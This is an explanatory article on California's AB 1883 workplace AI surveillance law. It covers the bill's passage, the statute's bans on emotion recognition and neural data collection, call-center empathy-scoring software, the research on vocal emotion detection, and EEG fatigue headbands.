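# California's AB 1883 and the regulation of AI surveillance at work

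## What the bill was, and what the law now says

Assembly Bill 1883 (AB 1883) is a 2026 California law on workplace surveillance tools, which are systems and devices that collect information about employees other than through a person's direct observation. Starting January 1, 2027, it bars employers from using such tools that rely on artificial intelligence (AI) to judge people's emotional states or collect data from employees' nervous systems. Assembly member Isaac Bryan, a Los Angeles Democrat, wrote the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026. It is Chapter 853 of that year's statutes and forms sections 1580 to 1583 of the state's Labor Code.

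CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), a page that collects the bill's versions, votes and committee papers, includes a short history of workplace surveillance written by Assembly staff. The history starts with the Pinkerton detectives of the 1850s, who monitored workers and infiltrated unions for employers. Next comes Henry Ford timing his workers' motions with a stopwatch, followed by punch clocks, closed-circuit cameras and, from the 1980s, computer monitoring. For most of that time, someone had to watch the footage or read the logs, which limited how much an employer could take in. AI tools remove much of that limit, and some also draw conclusions about the person. Emotion recognition software, for instance, infers how someone feels from voice, face, words or bodily signals.

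AB 1883 began as a much broader bill than the law it became. On July 1, 2026, the Bay Area radio station KALW reported that the bill was advancing in the Legislature. Its report, *New bill aims to regulate invasive technology* (2026), described the bill as a measure against technology that tracks movements and infers sensitive personal information. By then Bryan had agreed to remove most of what that description covers. Many summaries still in circulation describe an older version, so claims about the law are best checked against the text Newsom signed, which GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces in full.

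### How the bill passed

A California bill starts in one house of the Legislature, which for AB 1883 was the Assembly, and goes first to the policy committees that cover its subject. If it would cost the state money, it then goes to that house's Appropriations Committee, which places the more expensive bills on its "suspense file" and later decides on all of them at a single hearing. Bills the committee holds usually die without a floor vote. If the bill survives, the full house votes on it and the other house repeats the process. If the second house changes the text, the first must agree to the changes, a step called concurrence, before the bill goes to the governor to sign or veto.

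AB 1883 passed through the suspense file in both houses. Bryan's earlier attempt, AB 1221 of 2025, did not get out of the Assembly's suspense file. AB 1898, a 2026 bill by Assembly member Nick Schultz that would have required employers to tell workers about AI tools, did not get out of it either.

| Date (2026) | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| February 12 | Bryan introduces the bill | |
| March 18 | Assembly Labor and Employment Committee | 5–0 |
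| April 16 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 11–2 |
| April 29 | Assembly Appropriations Committee sends it to the suspense file | |
| May 14 | Assembly Appropriations Committee releases it | 10–1 |
| May 27 | Assembly floor | 52–12 |
| June 29 | Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–1 |
| July 1 | Senate Labor, Public Employment and Retirement Committee | 4–1 |
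| August 3 | Senate Appropriations Committee sends it to the suspense file | 7–0 |
| August 13 | Senate Appropriations Committee releases it | 5–2 |
| August 28 | Senate floor | 28–9 |
| August 30 | Assembly concurs in the Senate's changes | 56–8 |
| September 30 | Newsom signs | |

Sources differ on two of these entries. The bill's action history gives the Senate floor vote as 28–9, and CalMatters adds a journal page number for that count. LegiScan's *CA AB1883* (2026), another tracking page, has the same history but also a roll call with 29 ayes, 9 noes and 2 absences. The reason for the difference is unclear. The journal reference makes 28–9 the better-supported figure, and the bill needed only 21 votes to pass. California Farm Bureau's *Numerous Bills Restricting Common Workplace Technologies Advance* (2026) mistakenly dates the first committee vote to April 8. The hearing date on the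 committee's own analysis, the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *AB 1883* (2026), is March 18, and both tracking pages give the same date.

The Legislature amended the text six times. The most significant amendment, on July 2, cut a longer list of prohibitions to the two that became law. It dropped those on facial recognition, gait analysis and inferences about union activity, among others. Bryan had agreed to the change in the Senate Privacy committee on June 29, in response to concerns about the bill's breadth, but that committee could not process it before the Labor committee met two days later, so the Labor committee adopted it. On August 13 the Senate removed the bill's coverage of independent contractors and the right of workers to bring their own lawsuits. On August 21 it replaced "worker" with "employee" throughout and reworded the central prohibition. The Assembly passed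 the narrower bill on August 30 by a larger majority than it had given the broader version in May.

Descriptions of the bill have lagged behind its text, including in official papers. GovBuddy's summary, marked as verified on October 2, lists restrictions on facial recognition and a right for employees to sue. Neither is in the statute, which is copied correctly further down the same page. California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026), dated September 4, describes a private right of action, which would let affected people sue directly, although the Senate had removed it three weeks earlier. The Senate's floor analysis of August 24 repeats a statement by Bryan that the bill stops employers from inferring immigration status or the likelihood of unionizing, but the Senate had deleted that part on July 2. The Associated Press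 story in ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes a ban on predicting a worker's emotional state from biometric data that is not in the statute.

Newsom signed the bill on the last day he had to do so. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) lists three other workplace laws that he signed with it:

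- SB 947 stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers.
- SB 951 adds AI-related information to the notices that employers must already give before mass layoffs.
- AB 1331 generally prohibits technological surveillance in workplace bathrooms.

The Governor of California's official announcement was *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Newsom's statement, which Newsroom America carried in *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), was about the whole package. "AI should expand opportunity – not come at the expense of workers and families," he said, adding that California was "putting people at the center." He did not mention emotion recognition or neural data in the statement. He told reporters that the state had "to do a lot more in the absence of federal leadership," and ABC News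 reported that he left open the possibility of a special legislative session on AI.

Newsom's 2025 veto of SB 7 gives a better idea of what he was willing to sign. That bill covered automated decision systems (software that makes or assists decisions about people, such as discipline or dismissal), and he rejected it because it placed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools." By the time AB 1883 reached him, it imposed no notification duty and named two specific uses of AI. Senate staff attributed the cuts to concerns about breadth and did not mention the veto, but the result is close to what he had asked for.

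### Supporters and opponents

The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) and Teamsters California sponsored the bill, which in California means they promoted it from outside the Legislature. The unions argued that AI tools turn workers' bodily signals into judgments that may be unreliable or biased, for example by labeling some ways of speaking as aggressive.

Business opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, the technology trade group TechNet and the Security Industry Association. Their coalition accepted that some limits might be reasonable but argued that a blanket ban would also stop legitimate uses, such as in-vehicle tools that detect unsafe driving. Local government groups, including the League of California Cities and the California State Association of Counties, objected that the bill's definition of a surveillance tool covered routine equipment such as video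 cameras, ID badges and messaging platforms.

On August 24 the Senate's list had 38 organizations in favor and 55 against. Most opponents thus stayed opposed after the July cuts, although the letters that staff kept quoting often attacked provisions no longer in the bill. The Assembly's final analysis, for example, quotes the County of Fresno objecting to lawsuits by employees and to penalties of $500 "per employee." The Senate had removed the provision for those lawsuits on August 13, and the words "per employee" had been out of the bill since April.

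### What already protected workers

Article I, section 1 of the California Constitution makes privacy an inalienable right. State courts apply it to both private and public employers, but they decide case by case whether an intrusion was serious and whether the employer had good enough reasons for it. Since January 1, 2023, the California Consumer Privacy Act has let employees of the businesses it covers find out what data their employer holds on them, see it, and ask for its correction or deletion. It covers for-profit companies that have annual revenue above about $25 million (adjusted for inflation), deal in the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or get at least half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. It does not cover public employers or most small companies, and employees can sue under it only over data breaches. The Fair Employment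 and Housing Act, the state's anti-discrimination law, forbids employers to treat people worse because of race, religion, disability, sex, age, sexual orientation and other listed characteristics. A worker can use it to challenge a biased decision regardless of what software was involved, but it does not stop the employer from running the software.

The Penal Code also requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, and the Labor Code forbids recording employees in restrooms, locker rooms and changing rooms without a court order.

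None of this banned employers from inferring how an employee feels. Under the privacy act, an employee of a large company could ask to see their mood score, but the company could keep producing such scores. The advocacy group Oakland Privacy argued in its letter of support that AB 1883 would not duplicate the act, if only because it would protect people who work for public agencies and for firms too small for the act to cover. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection began more broadly in *AB 1883* (2026), saying that nobody should have to trade privacy for a job.

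### Who and what the law covers

Section 1580 contains the definitions. An employer is any person or public body, of any size, that employs someone or controls someone's wages, hours or working conditions, whether directly, indirectly or through an agent. Public employers include the state government, the University of California, the California State University, cities, counties, school and transit districts and every other state or local body. A final clause of the act declares the subject a matter of statewide concern, because charter cities run their own municipal affairs under the state constitution and could otherwise have argued more easily that the law did not bind them.

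The definition of employer covers labor contractors, including those who supply farm workers or recruit from abroad, and the businesses that buy labor from them. If a warehouse gets its packers from a temporary-work agency, both the agency and the warehouse are employers under this definition.

The law defines an employee as a person whom an employer employs, and "employ" as "to engage, suffer, or permit to work," a long-standing phrase in California wage law that also covers employers who merely let work happen. The August amendments excluded independent contractors. But calling someone a contractor in a contract does not settle their status, because Section 2775 of the Labor Code treats a person who works for pay as an employee unless the hiring business proves otherwise, with a long list of exceptions.

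Job applicants also appear not to be covered, because the employer does not yet employ them. Under the section's plain wording, an employer could use emotion-reading software on outside candidates but not on its own staff when they apply for a promotion. Senate staff, drawing on a 2021 UC Berkeley study, mentioned HireVue interview software that scored applicants on tone of voice and word choice.

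A workplace surveillance tool is any system, application, instrument or device that collects, or helps to collect, employees' data, communications, actions, biometrics or behavior by means other than "direct observation by a person." The section's examples include video and audio surveillance, time tracking and geolocation. A supervisor who walks the floor and notices that someone looks upset is not using a tool. Local governments were right that the definition covers nearly everything electronic in an office, but its breadth matters less than they feared because, under the signed law, owning or running a surveillance tool is not in itself an offense.

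The tool must also use AI. The definition, already in California's Government Code, covers an engineered or machine-based system that has some varying degree of autonomy and can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs" affecting physical or virtual surroundings. A model trained to sort voices into calm and angry plainly meets this definition. A fixed rule, such as an alarm that sounds whenever a pulse passes 120, arguably does not, because it infers nothing. Before July 2, most of the bill's prohibitions applied whether or not a tool used AI.

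### The two prohibitions

Section 1581 forbids an employer to use "a workplace surveillance tool that uses artificial intelligence on employees" for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state" or for "collecting neural data."

The prohibition on emotion recognition covers inferring an employee's emotions, so an employer may still record an employee's voice as long as no AI tool judges the speaker's mood. An employer violates the neural data prohibition just by collecting the data, even if nobody draws any conclusion from it. Neural data means information that comes from measuring what an employee's nervous system is doing, whether in the brain and spinal cord (the central part) or in the nerves outside them (the peripheral part). It does not include information inferred from nonneural signals. Both prohibitions apply even if the employer never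 disciplines anyone or otherwise acts on the result, and the section has no exception for employees who consent.

The law does not define "emotional state." The March version of the bill defined emotion recognition technology, tying it to biometric data and physical state and listing facial expressions, vocal intonation, gait, heart rate and skin conductance as examples. The April 13 amendment deleted that definition, so the ban is not limited to bodily signals and covers AI that judges mood from the wording of typed messages. The deletion also left no guidance on whether borderline conditions such as stress or tiredness count as emotional states, a question that matters most for safety equipment.

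Until August 21 the bill covered AI tools "capable of" doing these things, but the signed text uses "for" instead. An employer could have broken the law under the older wording by using a video-meeting program with an emotion feature that nobody had ever switched on, but an unused feature should not be enough under the signed text. The Assembly's last analysis, which members had for the August 30 vote, still describes tools "capable of" recognizing emotion, so it is unreliable on this point.

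Even the final wording can be read in two ways. If "for" modifies the employer's use of the tool, the employer must be using it to read emotions. If "for" modifies the tool's use of AI, it is enough that the software reads emotions when used on employees. A company that buys a monitoring package to track working hours and ignores the mood scores that come with it would probably escape liability on the first reading but not on the second. The law is not yet in force, and no court has decided between the two readings.

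The ban could also be considerably wider because section 1581 refers to "an individual's" emotional state, not an employee's. The employer has to use the tool on employees, but on the literal text the person whose feelings the AI infers can be someone else, such as a customer on a monitored phone call. The drafting history gives this reading some support. On August 21 the Senate changed "worker" to "employee" throughout the bill, including in the definition of neural data, but left "individual" alone. However, the law's evident purpose is to protect people at work, and "individual" may simply have been kept from the April draft without much thought. An employer that wants to be safe would have to assume the wider meaning. On either reading, the ban does not cover a system that reads only shoppers' faces and collects nothing on staff, because the employer does not use it on employees.

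### The exemption for aircraft and defense work

Section 1583 exempts some uses of surveillance tools related to the development of aircraft for the national airspace, or of products and services for national security, military, space or defense purposes. The May 18 amendment introduced this exemption. It applies only to operations covered by a federal statute, regulation or binding contract, and only where using the tool is "reasonably necessary to comply" with that federal requirement.

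A defense manufacturer therefore gets no general exemption. If a federal contract required it to monitor engineers on a classified program in a way that needed a forbidden tool, it could use the tool on that program but not in its payroll office. The aircraft branch covers "development," so an airline that only flies planes would need a different exception. It is hard to say how often federal rules make emotion recognition or neural monitoring necessary, and the committee analyses give no example.

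### A test for any tool

The definitions, prohibitions and exemption can be arranged as a series of questions. If the answer to any of the first five is no, section 1581 does not apply.

1. Is the user an employer? Private businesses of any size, public bodies, labor contractors and their clients all qualify.
2. Does the employer use the tool on employees? Genuine independent contractors do not count, and job applicants probably do not.
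3. Does the tool collect information about employees, or help to collect it, other than through a person's direct observation? For electronic systems the answer is almost always yes.
4. Does the tool use AI, in the sense that it infers from its input what output to produce?
5. Does the employer use it for recognizing, inferring or predicting someone's emotional state, or for collecting neural data? Either is enough. A feature that is present but switched off is not.
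6. Does the use fall under section 1583? Both parts must hold: the work is aircraft development or national security, military, space or defense work, and the tool is reasonably necessary to meet a federal requirement covering it.
7. Does the employer use the tool to ensure safety? Section 1581(b) has a clause on this, and its reach is open to dispute.

If the first five answers are yes and the last two are no, the employer is breaking the law. The Labor Commissioner (the head of the state division that enforces the Labor Code) or a public prosecutor can then act, with penalties of up to $500 per violation.

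A county might run AI software over its staff's email to find out which departments are growing frustrated. The county is an employer and its staff are employees. The software collects their communications and uses AI to infer how they feel, and it doesn't matter that no biometric data is involved. No federal requirement applies and the purpose is not safety, so the county may not do this from January 1, 2027. If it reconfigures the software to flag only messages that contain confidential files, the answer to the fifth question becomes no and the county may keep using it. A badge reader that logs when employees enter the building is excluded at the fourth question, unless the county adds AI to it.

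## Call-center software that judges a worker's tone of voice

Bryan mentioned call centers before any other workplace when he presented the bill to the Senate Privacy committee on June 29, 2026. He said employers there may require workers to use software that analyzes the emotion in their calls, nudges them to speak differently and sends data to supervisors. One of his two witnesses worked under such software at Kaiser Permanente, the health care company. Call centers are also a good first test of section 1581 because vendors sell them products ranging from software that simply times calls to software that scores how much an agent (the employee on the phone) seems to care.

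### How the software works

Call centers already record many of their calls, and emotion recognition software analyzes the same audio. It divides the sound into short segments and measures each one. The basic measurements are pitch, pace, energy (roughly, loudness) and the length of pauses. Others cover the whole conversation, such as how often one person talks over the other. AWS Marketplace's *Cogito Dialog*, a sales listing for one of the best-known products, also lists mimicry, turn taking, tenseness and harmonicity, which is how much of a voice consists of regular vibration rather than breath and noise. Many newer systems use a neural network to identify the relevant patterns in the sound instead of relying on hand-picked measurements.

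Many products also turn the speech into text to analyze the words. A patent for empathy-scoring software, reproduced on USPTO.report, describes a system that takes tone, pitch, volume and speed from the sound wave and runs speech recognition on the same recording. Other tools concentrate on language. *Understand agent empathy analysis*, a help page from the large call-center vendor Genesys, describes one that sorts each of the agent's phrases into empathetic, neutral or unhelpful and then gives the agent an overall score between -100 and +100.

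To train the model, people listen to thousands of recorded clips and label each one with an emotion, such as calm, frustration or warmth. The model learns which combinations of these measurements tend to go with each label. On a new call, it predicts the label those listeners would probably have chosen. It has no direct information about what the caller or worker felt, and the listeners usually had none about the speakers in the clips.

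Suppose an agent has to tell a caller that an insurer will not pay for a procedure. The agent speaks fast, in a flat pitch, and twice starts talking before the caller has finished. The model compares the last half minute with its training examples and puts the chance that a listener would call it "empathetic" at 20 percent. The call center has set its alert at 30 percent, so a message on the agent's screen suggests a warmer tone. If the agent slows down and leaves longer pauses, the score rises and the message disappears. The software then adds the call to the agent's average, which a supervisor can look up. (The numbers here are made up.)

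According to Cogito's product page *Augment Humans*, cues can appear as slide-in alerts or inside the agent's usual software, and employers can change how often they appear based on the type of conversation or the employee's length of service.

### Cogito, Verint and their customers

The Legislature's papers use Cogito as their main example of emotion recognition but get its history wrong. The unions' letter in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026) calls the developer "Verint, formerly known as Cogito," and the Assembly's final analysis in August repeats the mistake. Cogito was a separate company until Verint, which makes call-center software, bought it on October 11, 2024, for $38.2 million, plus up to $23.2 million more. According to Balto, a competitor, Cogito began in 2007 as a spinout from the MIT Media Lab.

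Cogito (2023) announced that one telecommunications company had given Cogito's software to 30,000 agents. *Emotional Intelligence*, an earlier article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that at least three dozen American call centers were using it.

The bill's sponsors wrote that software at two insurers, MetLife and Humana, checked whether agents sounded happy and receptive, and that supervisors received reports on which agents had triggered the most suggestions. A 2019 *New York Times* article by Kevin Roose, which committee staff also cite, supports part of this for MetLife. It describes an agent whose screen showed a speedometer when he talked too fast, a coffee cup when he sounded sleepy and a heart when he needed to show more empathy. For Humana, Best Practice AI, a site that collects business uses of AI, describes a system that detects changes of tone and people talking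 over each other. These accounts do not establish that either insurer uses the software in California today.

Verint still sells the technology, now under other names. Its "Coaching Bot" guides agents during calls, and its "CX/EX Scoring Bot" rates customer and employee experience on every call in real time. On its website, Verint promises insight into the "emotional connection between customers and agents." CX Today's *Verint Acquires Cogito, Develops a Bot That Scores Live Customer Conversations* reports that Cogito's technology evaluates more than 200 signals from sound and words, and that supervisors get alerts recommending when to step in or give praise.

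Verint's page does not explain what goes into an employee experience score. Section 1581 bans using the score if it estimates how the agent feels during a call, but not if it only adds up silences and call lengths. To find out whether the ban applies, a California employer would have to ask Verint what the software infers.

### The Kaiser worker's testimony

Nicole Pion (the spelling in CalMatters' automatic transcript) testified at the June 29 hearing that she had worked for four years as a teleservice representative at Kaiser's advice and care center in Sacramento, where she is one of the first people patients reach. She said Kaiser had recently introduced software that scored every call for empathy and sympathy. She has had a hoarse voice all her life, and she said the software continually rated her as lacking empathy and showed pop-ups with corrections while she was talking to patients.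 She called this discriminatory because she cannot change her voice. She also said the pop-ups could distract her from something a patient was saying and so delay care.

This is one worker's account, and the committee had no scores or recordings to compare it with. It is technically plausible, because hoarseness comes from irregular vibration and escaping air, both of which lower a voice's harmonicity. A model trained on few hoarse voices could easily misclassify that sound as coldness. Software that compares workers with their own usual voice should make this mistake less often than software that applies the same standard to everyone. The worker did not name the product, so it is unclear which kind Kaiser was using or whether it measured harmonicity.

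Kaiser has tried at least two other tools of this sort. The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026) reports that in summer 2024 the company began testing AI that rated empathy and tone in the voices of advice nurses and their patients. Nurses signed a petition for patient privacy, more transparency and respect for their professional judgment. The tests ended that November, but union representatives heard that managers might bring the program back. One nurse told The Markup that the AI "would grade us wrong all the time." Kaiser declined to answer questions about the tool, including whether patients had known about it, but said its contact-center tools support quality assurance and that people review the results.

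The other tool is in Kaiser's Northern California pharmacy call center, which has sites in Livermore and Sacramento. NiCE's *Case Study*, a vendor's account of that project, describes software that automatically scores empathy and guides agents during calls. Neither account identifies the software the witness described.

The opponents' two lead witnesses did not defend this kind of software at the hearing. Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association contrasted it with the safety systems he wanted to protect, saying the proponents' concerns were about tools that measure individual employees' performance and disposition. The business coalition had asked in writing to keep tools that flag inappropriate behavior during customer interactions, but the Legislature did not add an exception for those tools.

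### Can a voice reveal a feeling?

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, 2019) reviewed decades of research on whether people who feel an emotion reliably make the expected face, whether that face is specific to that emotion, and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations. The link between emotion and expression was often better than chance, but it varied too much for anyone to read a feeling from a face with confidence. Barrett has said that people scowl less than 30 percent of the time when they are angry, and they also scowl when they are concentrating.

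The review was about faces, and the evidence on voices is somewhat more favorable. *Communication of Emotions in Vocal Expression and Music Performance* (Juslin and Laukka, 2003) reviewed 104 studies of vocal expression and found that listeners recognize emotions such as anger and sadness well above chance, even across cultures. In most of those studies, however, actors portrayed the emotions and listeners had to name them.

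Even people have difficulty identifying emotion from voice alone. Houwei Cao and colleagues (2014) recorded 91 actors for CREMA-D, a dataset of emotional speech. Listeners who heard only the sound chose the intended emotion from six options 41 percent of the time, compared with about 17 percent for random guessing. Real calls should be harder to judge, because a call-center agent's job includes sounding pleasant regardless of mood.

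In *Mapping the Passions*, published in the same journal issue, Alan Cowen and colleagues (2019) disagreed with Barrett's pessimism. They argued that researchers can learn little about what expressions can reveal in general by testing six stereotyped ones. In their view, people distinguish dozens of emotions in faces, bodies and voices, and machine learning on large datasets could map them. Cowen later founded Hume AI, one of the companies whose products the labor federation's witness criticized at the June hearing.

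The software's results depend heavily on the recordings used. On IEMOCAP, a long-used dataset of about 12 hours of conversation between ten actors, good systems choose correctly among four emotions roughly three times out of four. A 2025 contest at Interspeech, a speech-technology conference, used natural speech from podcasts and eight emotion categories. The best entries scored only a little above 0.4 on macro F1, where 1 is perfect.

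F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R). For anger, precision is the share of clips labeled angry that are angry, and recall is the share of all angry clips that the software finds. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), so a system that finds half the angry clips and is right half the time when it labels a clip angry scores 0.5. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each emotion, so good results on a common emotion don't hide poor results on rare ones.

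Part of the gap between the two datasets comes from one having eight categories instead of four, and newer models may well have narrowed it. But in both datasets, listeners supply the "right" answers, and they often disagree with one another. A better model would match listeners' judgments more closely, but that alone would not show what the speaker felt.

Errors also affect some people more than others. In *Gender De-biasing in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2019), Cogito's own researchers, Cristina Gorrostieta and colleagues, found that their models were less accurate for women than for men at judging how emotionally activated a voice was, although a change in training reduced the gap. *Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2023), by Johannes Wagner and colleagues, found that newer models performed about equally well for men and women but still unevenly from one speaker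 to the next. The second result is closer to the Kaiser worker's complaint, since a tool with good average accuracy can still misjudge one person's voice on every call.

Speech-recognition errors can also affect tools that work from transcripts. Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems in *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020) and found average word error rates of about 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. Those systems are now old, so the results are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is today. There is much less evidence on people with voice disorders or other disabilities.

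Supporters of the bill drew different conclusions from this uncertainty. Senator Christopher Cabaldon, who chairs the Senate Privacy committee, said the public could not yet trust AI to judge emotions accurately and without discrimination, but that this might change in several years. Oakland Privacy's letter objected regardless of accuracy, because it considered how people feel on a given day to be part of privacy. On that view, a more accurate tool would be more intrusive. Section 1581 has no exception for accurate tools and no expiry date, so better technology would not make these uses legal unless the Legislature changed the law.

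### The evidence on benefits and stress

Defenders of the software can fairly compare it with the grading it replaced. Before Kaiser's pharmacy center adopted it, quality staff graded a small selection of calls by ear. Joenil Mistal, a Kaiser manager, told NiCE that the center had gone from sampling two calls to measuring 1,000. A human grader can be biased or in a bad mood, and a score based on two calls depends a great deal on luck. Measuring more calls does not solve the Kaiser witness's problem, however, because a model that misjudges hoarse voices will do so on all 1,000.

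NiCE reports that the time agents in the pharmacy project spent unavailable for calls fell by 49 percent within a year. It also says that customer satisfaction scores stayed high, evaluations took about half as long, and nearly 95 percent of agents were using the live guidance. Kaiser included union representatives in the pilot, and Mistal said the aim was to help agents, not to penalize them. Agents receive a "kudos" alert when their scores for empathy, active listening, ownership and questioning are all in range.

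Other vendors and their customers report gains too:

- Cogito credited its software with a 28 percent rise in customer satisfaction at Humana and a 63 percent rise in employee engagement during calls, according to Best Practice AI.
- Verint reports a 16 percent rise in a health plan's net promoter score, which measures how willing customers are to recommend a company.
- In a June 2024 press release, Verint described a bank whose call centers sold 48 percent more over two months with the Coaching Bot.

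None of these accounts describes a comparison group, so it is hard to know how much of the change came from the software. They also measure business results, not whether the software identified anyone's feelings correctly. A prompt to slow down may help a confused caller even if the agent was never impatient.

The evidence for live guidance in general is better. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) covers more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer gradually introduced an AI assistant. Agents with access to it resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour, and customers treated them more politely. The assistant suggested replies in text chats, so employers can get at least some of the benefit of AI coaching without scoring how their workers feel.

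The Markup describes a 2023 survey of call centers in four developed countries by Virginia Doellgast of Cornell University and Sean O'Brady of McMaster University. Where employers used AI for management or monitoring, workers had less time between calls and were more likely to feel emotionally drained. Nearly half of the respondents said AI tools made their jobs more stressful. The survey cannot prove that AI caused the strain, because call centers that push their workers hard may also be the ones that buy monitoring software. But an earlier study by the same researchers also linked performance monitoring to emotional exhaustion.

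*Emotion AI at Work* (Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Nazanin Andalibi, 2023) reports on interviews with 15 American workers about emotion recognition. The workers saw it as a deep violation of privacy, and the paper concludes that people might fake emotions to keep their real ones private. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common this is. But if workers do fake emotions for the software, its scores become a less reliable measure of how they feel, and the workers have to put in extra effort.

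### Which versions the law bans

These products combine several functions, so how AB 1883 applies depends on what the employer uses each function for. The table assumes that a California employer uses the software on its own employees and that neither the safety clause nor the federal exemption applies.

| What the software does | Does section 1581 ban it? |
|---|---|
| Labels the agent as angry or frustrated from tone of voice | Yes |
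| Scores the agent's empathy from tone of voice | Very probably |
| Scores the agent's empathy from words alone | Arguable |
| Scores the customer's mood, and the employer rates agents by it | Arguable |
| Scores only the customer's mood, with no data on agents | Probably not |
| Follows an instruction to describe the agent's mood in a call summary | Yes |
| Adds an unrequested remark to a summary that the agent "sounded annoyed" | Arguable |
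| Counts interruptions | No |

A vendor of software that scores agents' empathy could argue that empathy on the phone is a skill rather than an emotional state, since an agent can sound caring while feeling nothing. The drafting history somewhat supports this argument. The March version of the bill covered technology that inferred a worker's "internal emotional and behavioral state," while the final text mentions only emotional state.

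The evidence that the bill covers this software is stronger. The Assembly's final analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, lists Cogito's technology among the tools the bill would regulate, and the Kaiser worker testified about an empathy score. Courts can consult such material when a statute's wording is unclear. Software that judges tone also has to treat some voices as warm and others as cold, which is hard to separate from judging emotion.

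The vendor's argument is stronger for tools that analyze only words. A tool that checks whether an agent said "I'm sorry to hear that" detects a phrase without inferring feelings. Genesys's tool falls in between, because it rates the empathy that the agent's language conveys.

**Customer sentiment.** Whether "an individual's" emotional state includes a customer's is an open question, and it matters most here. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg paraphrased the wording as "an employee's" emotional state, which would leave customer scores outside the ban. Even if the wording does include customers, a call center could probably still record the two sides of a call separately, run the software only on the customer's side, and use the results to find out which products annoy people.

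The risk grows when employers use customer sentiment scores to manage staff. Kaiser's pharmacy center, for example, charts sentiment trends across its teams. If a supervisor ranks agents by how unhappy their callers sound, the employer is using the software on employees to infer an individual's emotions, which the literal text forbids. The narrower reading would allow the ranking.

**Call summaries.** If the employer instructs a language model to rate each agent's mood from a transcript, the ban clearly applies. It is less clear whether the ban applies when the employer asks only for a summary of the customer's problem and the model adds that the agent "sounded annoyed." The model has inferred the agent's emotional state, perhaps from a few curt replies, but the employer can say it was using the model to summarize calls, not to read emotions.

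That defense depends on how courts interpret the word "for," and it becomes weaker if supervisors rely on such remarks. An employer can reduce the risk by instructing the model not to describe anyone's feelings and checking its summaries. The employer should also check whether the product includes other emotion analysis. Cogito, for example, advertises call summaries that combine a language model with its own emotion AI, so emotional analysis may be part of the design. A summary that only reports a customer's complaint about an annoyed agent is different, because the customer made the judgment.

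**Interruptions.** A program that counts how often two people speak at once may not use AI. Even if it uses a trained model to separate the voices, it outputs a count of interruptions, not an emotion. An employer can record that count, set a limit and discipline agents who exceed it without violating section 1581. That changes if the employer feeds the count into a model that predicts frustration. This is a realistic possibility because Cogito used interruptions as one of the signals to train its software.

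## Headsets and wearables that record nervous-system activity

Some workplace products record electrical signals directly from the body, and for these the most important part of section 1581 is the ban on collecting neural data. The April analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection names two companies that sell such products to employers. Wenco, a mining-technology company, sells SmartCap, a headband that reads brain waves to estimate how close a driver is to falling asleep. Emotiv sells headsets that it has marketed to employers as a way to understand "a worker's true mental and cognitive state" and so improve their return on investment.

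### From brain waves to a fatigue score

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the skin to record the voltages, measured in millionths of a volt, that large groups of brain cells produce when they are active together. Researchers divide the signal by frequency into delta waves (below about 4 cycles per second, or hertz), theta (4 to 8), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (13 to 30). As people get drowsy, the slower waves usually become stronger compared with beta waves.

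Laboratory EEG often uses dozens of electrodes and a conductive gel. SmartCap has a few dry contacts of conductive thread, sewn into a band that sits on the forehead. SmartCap Technologies' *Fatigue Levels*, the maker's own account, describes how the device gets from there to a score:

1. Electronics in the band weaken everything above 40 hertz, and a small processor turns the signal into 256 readings per second.
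2. Once a second, the processor takes the last five seconds of signal and calculates how much power it has at each frequency.
3. It takes the power at each whole frequency from 1 to 13 hertz and divides it by the total power between 13 and 30 hertz. This gives 13 ratios that people with strong and weak signals can share.
4. A set of neural networks converts the 13 ratios into a fatigue level.
5. The device needs at least 17 seconds of signal, and it shows a level only when seven calculations in a row agree. If that doesn't happen within a minute, it shows "fatigue unknown."

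Suppose a driver's power at 6 hertz is 4 units and the total between 13 and 30 hertz is 8, a ratio of 0.5. Two hours later the first number has risen to 6 and the second has fallen to 4, so the ratio is 1.5. The networks would probably treat that as a sign of drowsiness, depending on the other 12 ratios. (These numbers are made up.)

The developers trained the networks on data from people whose drowsiness they had measured in other ways. One measure was the Oxford Sleep Resistance Test, in which a person responds to a repeated signal and a run of missed responses suggests sleep. SmartCap's scale runs from 1 (hyper-alert) to 5 (involuntary sleep), but the product shows only levels 2 to 4. Level 4 means that the risk of a microsleep (a lapse into sleep that lasts a few seconds) is higher, not that one has happened.

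The driver sees and hears the alerts first. EU-OSHA's *Smart digital systems for improving workers' safety and health* (2024), a case study from the European Union's workplace safety agency, describes an unnamed headband that closely matches SmartCap. The headband sends the employer an alarm if the wearer stays at level 4 for two minutes, and employers can also review the results over time. Wenco's *Wearable technology for effective fatigue management* says the product helps identify "risk-prone operators" and can record location on public roads, including during regular commutes. The employer, as the customer, owns the data.

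### How well the headband detects fatigue

SmartCap Technologies says that the Monash University Accident Research Centre in Australia found the device "94.7% accurate" at identifying significant impairment from fatigue. That figure is the test's sensitivity, the share of real episodes the device caught, and does not account for false alarms.

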